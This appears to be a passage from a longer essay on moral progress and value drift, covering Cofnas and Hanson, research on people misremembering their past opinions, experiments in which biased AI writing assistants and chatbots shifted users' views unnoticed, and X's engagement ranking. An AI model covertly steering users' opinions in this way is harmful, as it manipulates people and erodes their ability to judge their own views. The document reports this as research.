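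Enslaved people had condemned slavery for even longer. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. The "earlier standpoint" usually means the standpoint of those with the power to enforce their views, though we tend to speak as if the whole population had shared it. Freeman belonged to that population too. Her belief that she ought to be free did not come from abolition, so her testimony lacks the defect that makes later approval uninformative.

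This is probably the best reply to the random-walk argument in the case of slavery. It also gives a methodological reason to listen to excluded people. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Elizabeth Anderson's view that unaccountable power makes people morally blind and that arguments alone seldom cure them. She thinks social movements, such as British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement, can unsettle a norm enough for people to reflect on it honestly.

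The reply works when the people whom an arrangement harmed objected to it at the time. It is less useful when they had come to accept it, as some women accepted their exclusion from politics, and it does not help with Armstrong's second cousins.

Starting from uncontroversial examples doesn't avoid the problem either. Dale Jamieson proposes that any acceptable measure of moral progress must count the abolition of slavery, the empowerment of marginalised groups and several other changes as improvements. He concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time, and a warrior society would have drawn up a different one.

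### Convergence without moral truth

The philosopher Michael Huemer defines liberalism as a broad outlook that recognises people's moral equality, respects their dignity, and opposes needless coercion and violence. He observes that societies around the world have been moving towards it for centuries on issues as different as slavery, torture and women's suffrage. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence unless people were gradually recognising that liberalism is true.

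The random walk has no answer to this, since it would send different societies in different directions. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers one. He accepts that the trend is real but denies that it takes moral truth to explain it. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Early humans lived under dominant males, much as chimpanzees do, until the other men banded together and overthrew them. All the nomadic foraging societies that anthropologists have observed forbid hierarchy, at least among men.
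2. Farming supported larger populations, which needed leaders and could field armies. Hierarchical societies then destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them.
3. Most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused, and when they get the chance they push for better treatment.
4. As societies become safer and richer, their members become more sensitive to violence and find it easier to feel for others, which makes them more liberal still.

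Self-interest and empathy explain most of this moral change, and Cofnas argues that neither is a way of detecting moral facts. He thinks empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors look after relatives and trade favours. The philosopher Colin Marshall holds that we can perceive moral truth through empathy, but Cofnas replies that anyone who believes this has to show why a capacity with such origins should be reliable.

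The order in which groups won their rights fits Cofnas's account rather well. American colonists demanded liberty for themselves while keeping slaves. French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man, then banned women's political clubs in 1793 and executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas asks why, if these men had discovered a truth about equality, they failed to apply it to the people around them. Equality has still mostly not been extended to foreigners. In a 2017 survey he cites, 57% of likely American voters thought the government spent too much on foreign aid, and only 6% thought it spent too little.

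Some apparent changes in values may not be real. Huemer points out that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and suggests that changing attitudes to killing are part of the reason. Cofnas answers that people never liked living among murderers, and that the rate fell because states became better at stopping them. The American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, presumably without a comparable change in how strongly Americans disapprove of murder.

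His account is less persuasive about animals. Concern for their welfare has grown across much of the world although they cannot organise or demand anything, so he has to explain it by empathy alone. Cofnas also discusses Hopster's explanation that countries that trade and share information come to share a moral outlook partly through conformity, but he thinks the pressure towards liberalism comes from within every society. If Hopster is even partly right, the countries did not converge independently, and fifty countries moving in the same direction provide much less evidence than fifty separate discoveries would.

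If Cofnas is right, Schwitzgebel's survey would show both magnetic values and a steady direction, but this would not settle whether there are objective moral truths. Cofnas's argument removes one reason to believe in moral realism, the view that there are such truths, though he accepts that it does not disprove that view.

Someone who measures progress by how people fare, and has no opinion about mind-independent moral truths, could accept Cofnas's whole history and still call abolition an improvement. Freeman's complaint was self-interested, but she was right that slavery was bad for her, and Cofnas's explanation depends on people disliking oppression and being better off without it. A defender of progress on these terms would only have to stop treating the spread of her values as evidence for them.

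### Survival as the standard

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that a culture goes wrong when it becomes less able to sustain itself, a standard that does not depend on what anyone approves of. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks competition between societies used to weed out harmful customs, a process he treats as natural selection working on culture. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will weaken this check, whereas Hanson thinks the check began to fail well over a century ago.

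Hanson compares culture to a car whose driver has to steer well enough for the speed and the state of the road. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into what he calls a single elite world monoculture. Cultures now rarely die. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and the most admired activists push for large moral changes that have little to do with whether a society can sustain itself.

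Hanson is worried about shared norms, which a person can't easily change alone, rather than technology or business methods, which firms and individuals can vary on their own. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, explains the biological comparison behind this concern. Hanson holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A world with very few cultures therefore loses the more important kind of selection, however much variety each culture contains.

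His main evidence is low fertility. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling every twenty years, would then come to dominate the world within a few centuries. Growth at that rate multiplies a group by 32 in one century and by about 1,000 in two.

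The forecast is open to doubt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a reply by someone who had interviewed Hanson, points out that innovation has depended on much more than the number of people, and that AI could more than make up for a shrinking population. Hanson agrees that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but this wouldn't make a culture's norms more adaptive.

Even if Hanson is right about all of it, it would not follow that the surviving culture was the better one. When farming societies first spread, they wiped out or absorbed the foragers they met, although Cofnas thinks the average early farmer was probably worse off in many ways than the foragers. Larger and more warlike hierarchies then did the same to smaller farming societies. By Hanson's standard, these were successes. A society that kept slaves and raised many children would also score better than one that freed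 its slaves and slowly shrank.

Hanson anticipates readers who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive so long as it achieves their other goals. He replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. This is a good reason to care about survival, but only as a means. If the descendants can survive only by giving up what their ancestors valued, their survival does not achieve what those ancestors wanted. The interviewer makes a similar point, suspecting that the reasoning is circular because we are supposed to save our culture to protect certain values from natural selection, yet the wish to protect those values is what endangers the culture.

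Hanson doesn't use survival as his only standard either. He says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help restore the pressures that once kept cultures adaptive, but he calls the costs of doing so severe, and survival alone cannot explain why they count as costs.

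## People who do not notice that their views have changed: an election panel and an AI writing assistant

People whose values have changed can still report how things looked to them before, if they remember accurately. A new parent can remember that she used to prefer her evenings free, and a Stockholm driver can presumably remember opposing the congestion charge. But psychologists have found for about fifty years that people's memories of their own opinions lean towards what they think now. People whose views have changed often believe they have always held their current ones.

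### Early experiments on remembered opinions

Having people write an essay against their own opinion can change it. Psychologists call this forced compliance, and in 1970 Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell used it to study what people remember afterwards. The opinions their subjects remembered holding beforehand closely matched the ones they held at the end. Bem explained this with self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they have just said and done. People who do this never consult their old attitude, so they don't feel it change.

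George Goethals and Richard Reckman got a similar result with group discussions in 1973. As Dean recounts in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they asked high school students about several social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. About two weeks later they put students who agreed with one another into discussion groups, each with a planted participant who had strong arguments for the other side. Opponents and supporters of busing both changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their first answers, the opponents remembered having been much more favourable than they had been, and the supporters remembered having been against busing. Students who had missed the discussions remembered their answers correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the errors. Those who took part said the discussion had, if anything, confirmed what they already thought.

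An objection published in 1975 concerned the order of Bem and McConnell's questions. People who have just stated their present attitude may give the same answer when asked about their past one, because they want to look consistent. If so, the experiment would have measured that desire more than memory.

*Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014), a student research project, tested this by reversing the order of the questions. The researchers recruited students who firmly believed or firmly disbelieved that television violence causes real violence. Two to twelve weeks later, each student read a long article arguing the opposite, and their beliefs moved by about two and a half points on a nine-point scale. Asking students about their past belief first did not improve their recall. Those who tried to recall their earlier rating first were off by an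 average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 for those who stated their present belief first.

Hessler and colleagues add that students' recollections followed their current beliefs and bore no significant relation to their original ones. The lack of a relation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had invited only people with strong views, so the original ratings were bunched near the ends of the scale and could hardly have predicted anything. But the size of the errors does not depend on this bunching, and it is enough to show that the order of the questions does not fully explain the errors.

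### The 2016 election panel

Elections are a good place to look for this kind of forgetting, because after a bitter primary many voters have to support someone they recently disliked. In *From Primary to Presidency*, Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 602 Americans in May 2016, when the presidential primaries were nearly over. Of these, 414 answered again shortly before the November vote, and 329 a third time in January, just before Donald Trump's inauguration. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 63% were Democrats, so they were not a representative sample of the electorate. This matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because the researchers were comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones.

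In each survey, participants rated Trump, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). In the second and third, they also tried to give the ratings they had given last time. Grady and colleagues then estimated how well these recollections followed the old ratings and the new ones. For memories of May, the result was roughly:

remembered rating = 0.37 × rating in May + 0.58 × rating now

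Ratings are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, and the formula leaves out a small adjustment for party. Among people who had given a candidate the same rating in May, those who now rated the candidate one standard deviation higher remembered their May rating as 0.58 standard deviations higher. The figures for January were almost identical, at 0.38 and 0.59. People's current ratings were a better predictor of the ratings they remembered than their actual earlier ratings were.

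Part of this gap may arise because people stay close to the answer they just gave. Nobody's feelings about a politician are precise to a single point on the scale, and a person who happens to click 64 instead of 60 will probably click something close to 64 again a minute later, when she tries to recall how she felt in the spring. The rating she recalls would then be closer to her current rating than to her old one, even if her feelings had never changed. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that the first answer may have anchored the second. They always asked for the current rating first, so their data cannot rule this out.

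Group averages are less open to the objection, because random clicks mostly cancel out. Democrats who had not supported Clinton in the primaries rated her 42 in May and 51 just before the election, but remembered their May rating as 47. They had warmed to her by more than eight points but were aware of fewer than four. Republicans who had preferred someone other than Trump gave him an average of 38 before the vote. In January, after his win, those still in the panel rated him 48 and remembered their earlier rating as 46. The comparison is rough because some people had left the panel, but it suggests that Republicans who warmed to Trump did not notice a good deal of the change.

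People who were more confident in their memories were, if anything, more biased. In the last survey, the researchers explained how current attitudes can distort memories of past ones and asked participants whether this might have happened to them. Only 24% said it might have, including people who said they had no idea. One participant whose rating of Trump or Clinton had moved by more than 30 points wrote, "I feel the same way now as then." Those who admitted the possibility showed slightly less bias in recalling their attitudes from May, but not those from the autumn.

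Grady and colleagues had also expected people to misremember whom they had supported, in favour of the eventual nominee. This prediction mostly failed. Among Democrats, 90% of those who had backed Clinton in the spring remembered their choice correctly, as did 91% of those who had not, so errors were about equally common in both directions. Among Republicans, 25% of those who had supported someone else remembered supporting Trump, while 13% of his original supporters remembered supporting someone else. There were only 111 Republicans, however, so the difference could be due to chance.

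People therefore seem to remember their choices better than their feelings. The comparison slightly favors choices, since someone can misremember a feeling by ten points on a hundred-point scale and still correctly remember supporting Sanders rather than Clinton. But a choice is also an event, and someone who argued about it over dinner or put a sign in the garden has those memories to help them recall it.

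Panel participants also read eighteen short news reports about Clinton and Trump, six of them invented, and said which events they remembered. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to remember the invented stories that suited Republicans, but there was no similar difference for the stories that suited Democrats. Among Republicans who had supported Trump in the primaries, 65% remembered at least one invented event, compared with 23% to 39% in the other groups.

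### Answers that people never gave

Swedish researchers have given people a false record of their own opinions. Their method is called choice blindness, after an earlier experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the other one. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén et al., 2018) applied it to current issues in Swedish politics. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with twelve proposals on health care, education and the environment, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale.

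Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they left about half of the altered answers uncorrected, both in the first experiment (140 people) and in a repeat (232 people). Half the participants only had to read the answer aloud. The others had to explain it, and those who had accepted an altered answer gave reasons for an opinion they had never expressed.

A few minutes later, participants rated the proposals again on paper. For the altered answers they had accepted, 73% of the new ratings in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the false side of the scale. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for answers that nobody had altered.

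These percentages overstate the effect somewhat, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when their original opinion was tentative, and tentative opinions are more likely to cross the midpoint anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, including those that participants caught, and all the unaltered ones, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. This comparison gives a smaller effect, though still a surprisingly large one for a changed mark on a tablet. The alteration moved opinions by 12 or 13 points out of 100 within the session. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

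Having to give reasons did not clearly protect people. Participants who had to explain themselves caught slightly more of the false answers than those who only read them out, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they failed to catch one, they moved about ten points further towards it, because they had found reasons for it and the reasons persuaded them. If endorsement means approving of something on consideration, then consideration ought to expose an opinion that is not one's own, and here it did not do so reliably.

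This makes it harder to justify giving a population's considered approval more weight than its unreflective approval. People can usually give reasons for a view they think is their own, so their ability to defend it is weak evidence of how they came to hold it.

### An assistant that finishes the sentence

In the Swedish experiments, a researcher had to plant the false answer, but a writing assistant that suggests the next few words can plant a view in ordinary use. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

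Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. Another group saw no suggestions but read a list of the model's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with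 questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided, which is more than a tenth of the distance between the extremes. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the assistant's influence did not come only from the information it supplied.

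About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This group was not randomly selected and probably included many people who disagreed with the suggestions, which would make a shift towards the assistant's position harder to find. It seems a writer can reject every one of the suggestions and still spend the whole essay thinking about the points in them.

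The second experiment measured change more directly, because the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those who wrote unaided did not.

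Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, but she mentions three possibilities. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, as Bem would have predicted, or they may simply have the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. If the arguments are just fresh in mind, the effect might wear off by the following week. If people infer their opinion from what they wrote, it could last longer, since they can still reread the essay.

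Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence. Most of those who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had affected their thinking. Failing to notice an influence differs from misremembering an earlier view, as people did in the election panel, because someone could know that her view had changed and still be wrong about what changed it.

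The two failures may be connected, however. People judged the assistant's fairness after they had written with it, when their opinions had just moved towards those in its suggestions. Suggestions look balanced to people who hold similar views. If this is part of the explanation, the participants were judging the assistant's influence by opinions it had given them, and a stronger influence would have seemed even fairer. An investigator who wants to know whether a tool is slanted would do better to ask people who have not yet used it.

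### Why a warning helped in one case and failed in another

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Both groups' views shifted as much as those of participants who were not told.

Warning people about a chatbot's political bias did make it less persuasive in one experiment. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economics with ChatGPT. Each participant held at least one belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the researchers instructed ChatGPT to talk them out of it truthfully in three exchanges. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a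 stronger version that added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a leading politician from that party.

| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

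The stronger warning also reduced complete reversals. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% of those who read no warning gave it up altogether, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a suspicious user can argue with a chatbot but not with an autocomplete suggestion. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared the transcripts and found that people who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. They treated ChatGPT as an opponent, which is easy in a conversation because the user can reply to each claim. An autocomplete suggestion offers possible next words for the user's own sentence, and she can only accept or ignore them. Ignoring every suggestion didn't protect people.

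The warnings also differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested two warnings that the model sided with people's political opponents, and both had a significantly larger effect than a general note that AI systems can be biased. Naaman says his team told people to be careful because the assistant was biased, which sounds more like the general note. Perhaps writers would resist an assistant they believed sided with the other party. Giving the partisan warning to people who write with autocomplete would be a simple way to test this.

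The results may also conflict less than they seem to. If a warning had reduced a half-point shift by 28%, it would have changed final opinions by about 0.14 points. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the autocomplete experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. Even the strong warning left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

Resistance is not always good, either. Judged by the economists' views, the people who argued back were defending a mistake. The warning helped them keep their earlier opinion, and would have done so whether or not that opinion was worth keeping.

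### Crediting the influence one approves of

People may systematically misjudge influence. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 120 people a field of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving to the right. Each participant gave an estimate, then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it. One algorithm was always correct, another overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and a third was right on average but erratic.

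Participants always answered first, so they could not simply copy the algorithms, but they still learned from them. Their own estimates became more accurate after they worked with the accurate algorithm, and they began to overestimate rightward movement after they worked with the biased one. This bias was small, about two points above their starting level. But in a follow-up with 50 people who saw only the biased algorithm, it grew with each round and averaged about five points.

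Glickman and Sharot asked participants how much each algorithm had affected them. Participants said the accurate one had affected them more, but both had changed their answers equally. People seem to notice an influence more readily when they think well of its source, or perhaps they are more willing to admit to it.

The researchers could show that one group had improved and the other had got worse because questions about dots have correct answers, but nobody can show this for a shift in how much people value privacy or obedience. If the pattern carries over to values, though, people will tend to remember the influences they are proud of, such as a book or a good teacher, and overlook the rest. Their account of how they got their values would then sound better than the truth and be poor evidence for a process test.

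### Opinions and values

These experiments don't show that anyone acquired a new value. Someone who comes to favour standardised tests may have heard that they help poor children, and may still be applying the same idea of fairness as before. The autocomplete experiments lasted a single session, not counting the earlier survey, and the Swedish ones lasted a week. A field experiment with X's ranking algorithm provides some evidence on whether such shifts persist in ordinary life.

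Deeper commitments are probably harder to change. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by David Sears and Carolyn Funk (1990) that followed Americans for almost four decades and found that their party affiliation did not change. Only a minority of their other political attitudes fluctuated, in small, consistent steps. In the Swedish experiments, the answers that the experimenters had not altered hardly changed in a week, and participants were more likely to notice a false answer when they held their original opinion strongly and confidently.

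A writing assistant probably won't turn a pacifist into a militarist in an afternoon, but she might not notice if it happened over thirty years. Small changes are hard to detect, and people's assumptions about themselves make them harder to detect. Grady and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who believed one of their traits was stable remembered it as more constant than it had been. Most people probably regard their values as among the most stable things about them. Grady and colleagues also mention studies of how people want doctors to treat them in grave illness, which is much closer to a person's values than a rating of Ted Cruz is. People's wishes changed over the years, yet most believed they had always wanted what they wanted now.

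The same assumptions can also make people overestimate how much they have changed. People who expect to have changed, for instance because they have just finished a self-improvement course, are more likely to remember their old selves as different. New parents expect parenthood to change them, and some may exaggerate how little they used to care about children. People who believe their society has made moral progress might likewise remember their grandparents as worse than they were.

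### What a population remembers of its old values

Suppose that memory for values did work like memory for candidates. In the invented example of an old and a new way of life, people first scored the old way 8 and the new way 3, and after the change they scored them 4 and 9. Let their memory of the first scores be a mixture of the true score and the present one, in the proportions 0.4 to 0.6, which is close to what Grady and colleagues found:

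remembered score for the old way = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6

remembered score for the new way = 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6

These people had preferred the old way by five points, and they now remember having slightly preferred the new one. They would see no reversal to approve or disapprove of, because they would believe they had always leaned towards the new way and now preferred it much more strongly. The proportions come from a few months of an election campaign and may be quite wrong for a generation, but people in this example will misremember which way they preferred whenever their present view counts for more than half of what they remember.

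When one person's views change without her noticing, friends who remember what she used to say can correct her. That check weakens when everyone's views change together. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy. Each person would find that the neighbours agreed and conclude that their own views had not changed.

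Dated surveys help here because they record people's views while they still hold them, though they don't show whether those views are right. Eliasson could show that support for Stockholm's congestion charge doubled because somebody had surveyed residents beforehand. If he had waited until 2011 and asked them what they used to think, many former opponents would probably have remembered milder objections, and the change would have looked smaller.

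The experiments also suggest how to use such records. Hessler and colleagues had an experimenter read some students their original answer before asking what they believed now, and those students reported a change of 1.7 points, compared with about 2.6 for the others. They may have wanted to appear consistent, or they may have taken their old answer as a reason to think again. Either way, researchers measuring drift should ask for the present view before revealing the old one. Someone other than the participants should keep the original answers, because participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study accepted half of the false answers that a tablet attributed to them.

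No surveys exist for most of the moral changes of the last two centuries, so historians have to rely on what people did and what they wrote down. If the election panel is any guide, actions are the better evidence, because people remember them more accurately and because they leave traces that don't depend on memory, such as Elizabeth Freeman's lawsuit.

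## X's ranking algorithm: a shift in opinion that outlasted the feed

The writing-assistant experiments measured the effects of a single sitting, but people use a social media feed for years. Actions such as replying to a post or following an account also affect what they see next. X, formerly Twitter, is a good place to study this because in 2023 it let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test the ranking without the company's help.

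### How engagement ranking works

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed puts them in order of what the person will probably do in response:

1. Software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on.
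3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.
5. The user's responses become training data for the next round of predictions.

The code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The example below uses that ratio with invented probabilities.

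| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.335 |
| A stranger's political insult | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. If she replies to say how wrong the insult is, and the model counts replies regardless of tone, it will predict more replies from her. If its estimate of her chance of replying to similar posts rises from 3% to 5%, their score rises to 1.37.

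From then on, her behaviour tends to bear the ranking out. She sees more insults, so she has more occasions to answer them. Posts that rank too low to reach her collect no clicks, and the model gets no evidence that she would have preferred them. If she follows the stranger, his posts join the candidates as something she asked for. An engineer who checked the predictions against her activity would find them accurate, but partly because the ranking had helped to produce the activity. Her clicks are then weak evidence that the feed suits her, for the same reason that later approval is weak evidence that a change was good. (Training a chatbot on its users' approval can set up a similar loop, with ratings in place of clicks.)

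### The 2023 experiment

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

About three quarters of them had been using the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one for each starting feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 626 stayed and 580 switched to the ranked one. Among those who started on the ranked feed, 1,918 stayed and 1,841 switched to the chronological one. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

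| | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every figure in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would move a person from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. The shift is modest, though fairly quick for a change of settings.

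People who switched the ranking on also ended up with views much like those of people who had used it all along. About 41% of each group viewed Zelensky unfavourably, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This would fit an effect that appears within weeks and then levels off. The evidence is only suggestive, because long-standing users of each feed had chosen it and may have differed to begin with.

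Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect from either switch on which party people identified with, or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. They tested X's ranking as it stood in the summer of 2023. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment in which researchers did shift this kind of polarisation noticeably, by moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in about 1,200 people's feeds.

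Opinions seem to have changed almost entirely among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to be sure about these subgroups. If the pattern is real, the feed mostly moved people further in a direction they already leaned, and they would probably find such a change easy to approve of.

### Following as the lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Political activists wrote 21% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one. The share from news organisations was 27% in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. Conservative posts rose from 15% to 17% under ranking, and liberal posts rose by about one point.

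Some of the people who had switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists they had found there. In these participants' chronological feeds, which contain only posts from followed accounts, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Someone in this group could have switched the ranking off, kept reading many of the accounts she had found through it, and truthfully said that she had chosen to read them.

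This also helps explain the second column of the table, since people who switched the ranking off kept the accounts they had followed while it was on. The research team had expected the algorithm to have some effect, but co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost (2026) that they had not expected the effects to run so clearly in one direction.

The conclusion that the shift outlasts the ranking is inferred from two different groups, one that gained the ranked feed and one that lost it. The experiment did not switch anyone to the ranked feed and then back again. People who choose a chronological feed tend to be older and better educated, and they may want more control over what they read. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured differences in personality could explain some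 of it. A third stage would test this directly by returning the 580 people who had gained the ranked feed to the chronological one and asking them the same questions some months later.

### Why the Meta experiments could have missed it

In an earlier, larger study during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

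The Meta study could only measure what happens when people lose a ranked feed they have already been using. If ranking affects opinion mainly early on, by introducing people to accounts that they then follow, both groups had been through that stage before the study began. In that case, finding no change in opinion after the ranked feed was removed would not show that ranking had no effect.

Part of the X experiment effectively repeats the Meta one. A team that had recruited only the 3,759 people already on the ranked feed would have found no political effect and might well have concluded that X's algorithm had none. Removing an influence is therefore a poor test of whether it ever had an effect. This doesn't show that Facebook's ranking changed people's opinions in earlier years, because the platforms differ and the Meta result could still mean that the ranking had no effect. Quitting a platform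 is a different test because it also removes the followed accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who quit Facebook for a time became less polarised.

### What users say they want

One could still defend the ranked feed by saying that it gives people what they want, and that following an activist is as free a choice as buying a newspaper. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the first claim by asking users. In February 2023, for each of 806 Americans, they collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet whether the person wanted to see more like it.

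Overall, people rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranked political tweets were also considerably angrier and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so by the company's usual measure they preferred it.

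Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because the re-sorting removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With only twenty tweets per person, the exercise can't show what a full feed built this way would look like. Still, it suggests that a platform that followed its users' stated wishes might please them more and show them fewer tweets they disagree with.

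Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed as a rough record of people's deliberate choices. They note that the ranking influences whom people follow over a longer period, and Gauthier and colleagues later found this effect. So for anyone who has used the ranked feed for long, the chronological feed is partly a product of the ranking, and the wishes they state in a survey may be too.

Epstein and colleagues came closer to measuring values in the strict sense. In autumn 2024 they had 715 American X users complete a standard inventory of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. They compared each person's order of importance for these values with their order in the feed, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30.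 The values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts scored −0.15, with a larger mismatch for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

Replies may be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched them much less closely, and Democrats' replies slightly opposed their values. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop like the one in the invented example. Their data included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

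In a related experiment, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2026) gave people a slider for each of the 19 values and re-ranked their feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one.

This mismatch is mildly encouraging. Users of the ranked feed still hold values by which they could object to it, so the feed has evidently not changed their values to match its ranking. A narrower gap in a future survey would be harder to interpret, because either the ranking or people's values could have changed to fit the other. Only a record of the same people's values from before they joined could distinguish the two cases.

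### How X has changed the ranking since 2023

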